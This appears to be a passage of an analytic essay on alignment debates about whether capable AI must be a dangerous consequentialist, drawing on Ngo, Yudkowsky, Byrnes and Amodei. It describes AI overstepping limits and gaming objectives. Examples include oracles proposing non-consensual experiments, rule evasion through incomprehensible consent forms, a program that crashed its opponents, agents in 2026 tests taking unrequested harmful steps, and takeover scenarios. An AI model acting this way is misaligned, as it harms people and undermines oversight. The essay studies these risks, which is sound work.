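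*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue based on a real conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, applies this idea to an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Suppose its builders have made it honest and ask it for a plan to cure cancer. Most conceivable plans don't work. Most of those that do involve acquiring resources, such as money, laboratories and patients, and there are many harmful ways to acquire them. Wentworth's character argues that harmless plans are rare because human values are complicated and few plans will respect all of them by accident.

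Suppose, for illustration, that 999 out of every 1,000 plans that would cure cancer would also harm people. An oracle that picked one of these plans at random would almost always return a harmful one. Reviewers who caught 99% of the harmful plans and never rejected a harmless one would approve one harmless plan and about ten harmful ones out of every 1,000, so an approved plan would have only about a 9% chance of being harmless.

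But no real system picks at random from all possible plans. A language model trained on human writing will mostly suggest what people would suggest, such as clinical trials with volunteers. Suppose that training makes each harmless plan 10,000 times as likely to come up as each harmful one:

| How the oracle generates plans | Harmless before review | Harmless after review |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all working plans | 0.1% | 9% |
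| Each harmless plan 10,000 times as likely | 91% | 99.9% |

So the number of harmful plans in existence tells us little until we know how the system generates its suggestions.

The danger returns if the oracle ranks plans by their chance of success. Suppose the best plan that uses volunteers has a 40% chance of working, and a plan that experiments on people without their consent has a 70% chance. The oracle will return the second plan if its search finds it, however rare such plans are, and a longer search is more likely to find it. This happens because the request left out something people care about. The optimiser's curse doesn't explain it, since the 70% forecast may be accurate.

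In a comment on the dialogue, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a grandmaster at chess, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form each time. It fails for chess, since programs beat grandmasters without harming anyone, but Ngo was willing to concede it for the galaxy. So the argument needs another premise to show whether it holds for curing cancer.

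Someone answered that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the real world. Ngo thought this made sense but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times it. Another reply was that even chess isn't safe, because an oracle looking for the surest way to win might suggest asking the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, to hint that the player knows about his affair. Ngo agreed that a more agentic system would do better at every task on his list. But a system can play superb chess without being that agentic, so training for superb chess gives us no reason to expect a system that is.

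Ngo thinks the important question is how agentic the first system that can do a given task will be. For curing cancer, the answer may depend on what the cure requires. If it requires a better model of how drugs affect cells, the task is fairly similar to chess, and doctors can run the trials. If it requires coordinating thousands of laboratories and governments, the system will have to predict and influence people, and the argument that it must pursue goals is much stronger.

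### Oracles and imitators

An oracle is one way to limit consequentialist reasoning, because it answers questions instead of choosing actions. Arbital objects that in many proposals, humans ask the oracle for plans and carry them out, which reintroduces the danger through the plans. People could ask only narrow questions, such as whether a drug will bind to a particular protein, but they would then have to do all the planning themselves. Arbital warns that this trade-off between safety and usefulness may have no solution.

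Another option is an imitator, which copies what a particular person would do in each situation instead of selecting actions by their consequences. Arbital's objection is that an AI can't imitate someone who is reasoning about consequences unless it represents that reasoning internally. This is true, but a good imitator would also copy the person's scruples. An exact copy of a careful cancer researcher would plan experiments but refuse to run them on people without their consent. The objection therefore shows that imitation doesn't remove consequentialist reasoning, but not that this reasoning is dangerous.

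An inexact copy is more worrying because it might reproduce the researcher's planning better than her scruples, particularly where it has no human example to follow. But accurate copies could still exceed human-level results. Running on fast computers, they could do much the same work as the fifty sped-up researchers in Yudkowsky's example.

Consequentialist reasoning might also develop without anyone intending it. Natural selection makes no forecasts, but it selected for reproduction strongly enough to eventually produce humans, who do. Arbital suggests that strong enough optimisation of a machine might likewise favour policies that include planning. The network that learned to plan in Sokoban without built-in search shows that this can happen in a single game. A capable system may also need to choose what to think about by considering where each line of thought would lead. Arbital concludes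 that limiting consequentialist reasoning is much harder than leaving out a component, but not that it is hopeless.

Ngo suggested that obedience might be as natural a goal for a mind as making paperclips. Yudkowsky replied that the world is too complicated for a manageable set of rules to replace a planner's judgment. This is a good reason not to replace planning with rules, but it has less force against a planner that searches only among plans that obey a few rules. However, according to Arbital, when a rule blocks the best route to an outcome, the next-best route is often a very similar one that the rule doesn't cover. For example, if the oracle is forbidden to propose experiments without consent, it might propose consent forms that nobody can understand.

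### Imitation as a source of ability

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns the way brains do, argued in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence) that an AI can do impressive things in only two ways. It can search for actions that achieve its goals, or it can copy what skilled humans do. Search methods include model-based planning and reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they led to a high reward. Byrnes expects these methods to produce ruthless systems by default, ones that don't care whether people live or die.

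He thinks today's language models get nearly all their ability from imitation, so he doesn't expect them to be ruthless. But he also thinks imitation can't reach superintelligence, so either language models will stay near the human level and another kind of AI will overtake them, or developers will modify them to use the full power of consequentialist reasoning. He expects a ruthless system in either case, unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

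Byrnes's evidence is that reinforcement learning and search often find solutions that nobody wanted. In a later FAQ, *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, he describes a program that evolved to play a form of noughts and crosses on an infinite board. It chose squares so far away that the opposing programs crashed, and it won by default. This was harmless because the program had no information about anything outside the game. Byrnes is happy for ruthless systems to play chess or design computer chips, but he worries about systems that make creative plans in the real world.

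Humans seem to be a counterexample, since Byrnes believes they also choose by reinforcement learning and search, yet most care about other people. He attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. Nobody knows how to write a similar reward into a program, although he thinks a solution probably exists. So he claims that powerful consequentialist reasoning will be ruthless if developers use the methods they have now, not that it has to be.

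The weakest part of Byrnes's argument is his claim about the limits of imitation. He asks what would happen if someone sealed millions of language models in a box with a simulated world for thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented language, science and industry. He thinks today's models couldn't do the same, because they can imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics but not the process of learning in between. To make progress on their own, the models would need some way to select which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that this selection would have to depend on results, and that it would gradually outweigh what the models had learned from people.

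A commenter objected that humans also invent things, so a good enough imitator would learn to do it. On this view, Byrnes has found a flaw in current models rather than a limit on imitation. The commenter added that developers now use much more reinforcement learning. Planning scores rose from GPT-4 to o1-preview, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. This supports the second point but isn't decisive, since the training may mostly have taught the model to make better use of abilities it had already learned from text.

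### Systems with many motives

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputes a different part of the pessimists' case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He rejects the assumption that AI models must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a purely consequentialist way. He says that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more psychologically complex, with many humanlike motives picked up from human writing. Anthropic sells such models, so Amodei has an interest in this being true. But he also warns that AI will "test who we are as a species" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*).

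The essay led to an argument over whether anyone holds the view that Amodei attacks. In the LessWrong discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology*, one contributor defends him against the charge that he invented it. In a similar dispute, Byrnes interprets Yudkowsky in *Foom and Doom 2* as expecting superintelligent systems to be pure consequentialists, which care only about future outcomes. A critic replies that Yudkowsky never said this and might accept an impure version, in which a system also cares about other things, such as keeping its word.

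On Amodei's view, a programming agent might understand that taking over the world would slightly raise its chance of finishing a piece of software. But if training has shaped it to write code rather than to maximise the probability that the code gets written, the thought may have no influence on it. People, too, often find nothing wrong with an argument and still don't act on it. The model that planned its way through grids but sometimes collected useless keys seems to mix planning with other behaviour in a similar way.

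Byrnes replies that having many motives doesn't make an AI safer unless one of them is concern for people. An AI that wanted paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips. This is a fair point about systems trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. It is less convincing for models that begin by imitating people, because their motives may include some concern for others. No one knows whether that concern would survive extensive further training.

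The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that a safe system doesn't need long-term goals that would still be good under extreme optimisation. If he is right, developers don't have to write down a perfect ranking of outcomes, and could build systems that aim to do the present task within certain limits. One objection is that customers will pay more for systems that pursue long-term results. Byrnes expects that if an AI doesn't want anything, developers will treat this as a defect and keep working until it does. He compares what they are trying to achieve to the moon landing, which wouldn't have happened if nobody had wanted it to.

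More optimistically, cooperation might keep AI systems in check. Even a callous system has reasons to behave well while it depends on people and their laws, and groups of cooperative systems might outcompete groups that betray each other. Byrnes answers that these reasons last only while humans have something to offer. AI systems might also cooperate with one another through contracts, or by running many copies of the same system, without caring about humans. And competition can't favour kind systems over callous ones unless somebody has first built a kind one.

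### What has happened since 2021

By 2026, language models were proving research-level theorems. How far people can trust these results depends on how the proofs are written. If a model writes a proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, and people only have to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what they think it does. If the proof is in ordinary mathematical prose, other mathematicians have to check it for mistakes.

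Ngo had expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of research while it was still far from general intelligence. He can claim to have been partly right about theorems, since the models became much better at mathematics without any sign that they wanted to take over the world. But Yudkowsky had said he wouldn't be surprised if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended. He thought a system might find proofs by combining a huge number of memorised patterns with a deep search, without ever becoming an agent.

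He also argued that success with theorems might not extend to safe scientific research, because there people have to judge results that no computer can check, and the system has to form hypotheses about the real world. Both men allowed for the theorems in advance, so the proofs don't settle the dispute. The kind of system that produced them is more informative. Yudkowsky had imagined a specialised prover, but the models that now prove theorems can also write software and advise on business. This suggests that abilities carry over between domains, as he claimed, but the same models show that broad ability can exist without an obvious drive for power, as Ngo claimed.

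In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test took harmful steps that nobody had requested, apparently to complete their tasks. Yudkowsky's side can read these as early cases of what it predicted, since the agents had ordinary tasks and went outside the limits people had intended while searching for ways to succeed. Ngo's side can reply that the agents were pursuing the immediate task, not a long-term aim, and that developers noticed and could respond. Amodei's view also fits, because an agent with many motives will sometimes act on a bad one. Byrnes could take the incidents as a sign that reinforcement learning already influences language models more than he believed.

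The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence for any of them. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected less than five years to pass between roughly human-level AI and AI that could destroy the world, and people still disagree about whether that period has begun.

An experiment on weaker systems could provide better evidence. Researchers could take two copies of a model, train one only on scientific problems and the other on tasks that reward influence over people, and test both on both kinds of task. If Ngo is right, the scientific copy should improve much more at science than at gaining influence. If Yudkowsky is right, much of its improvement at science should carry over to gaining influence, and the share that carries over should grow as the scientific problems get harder.
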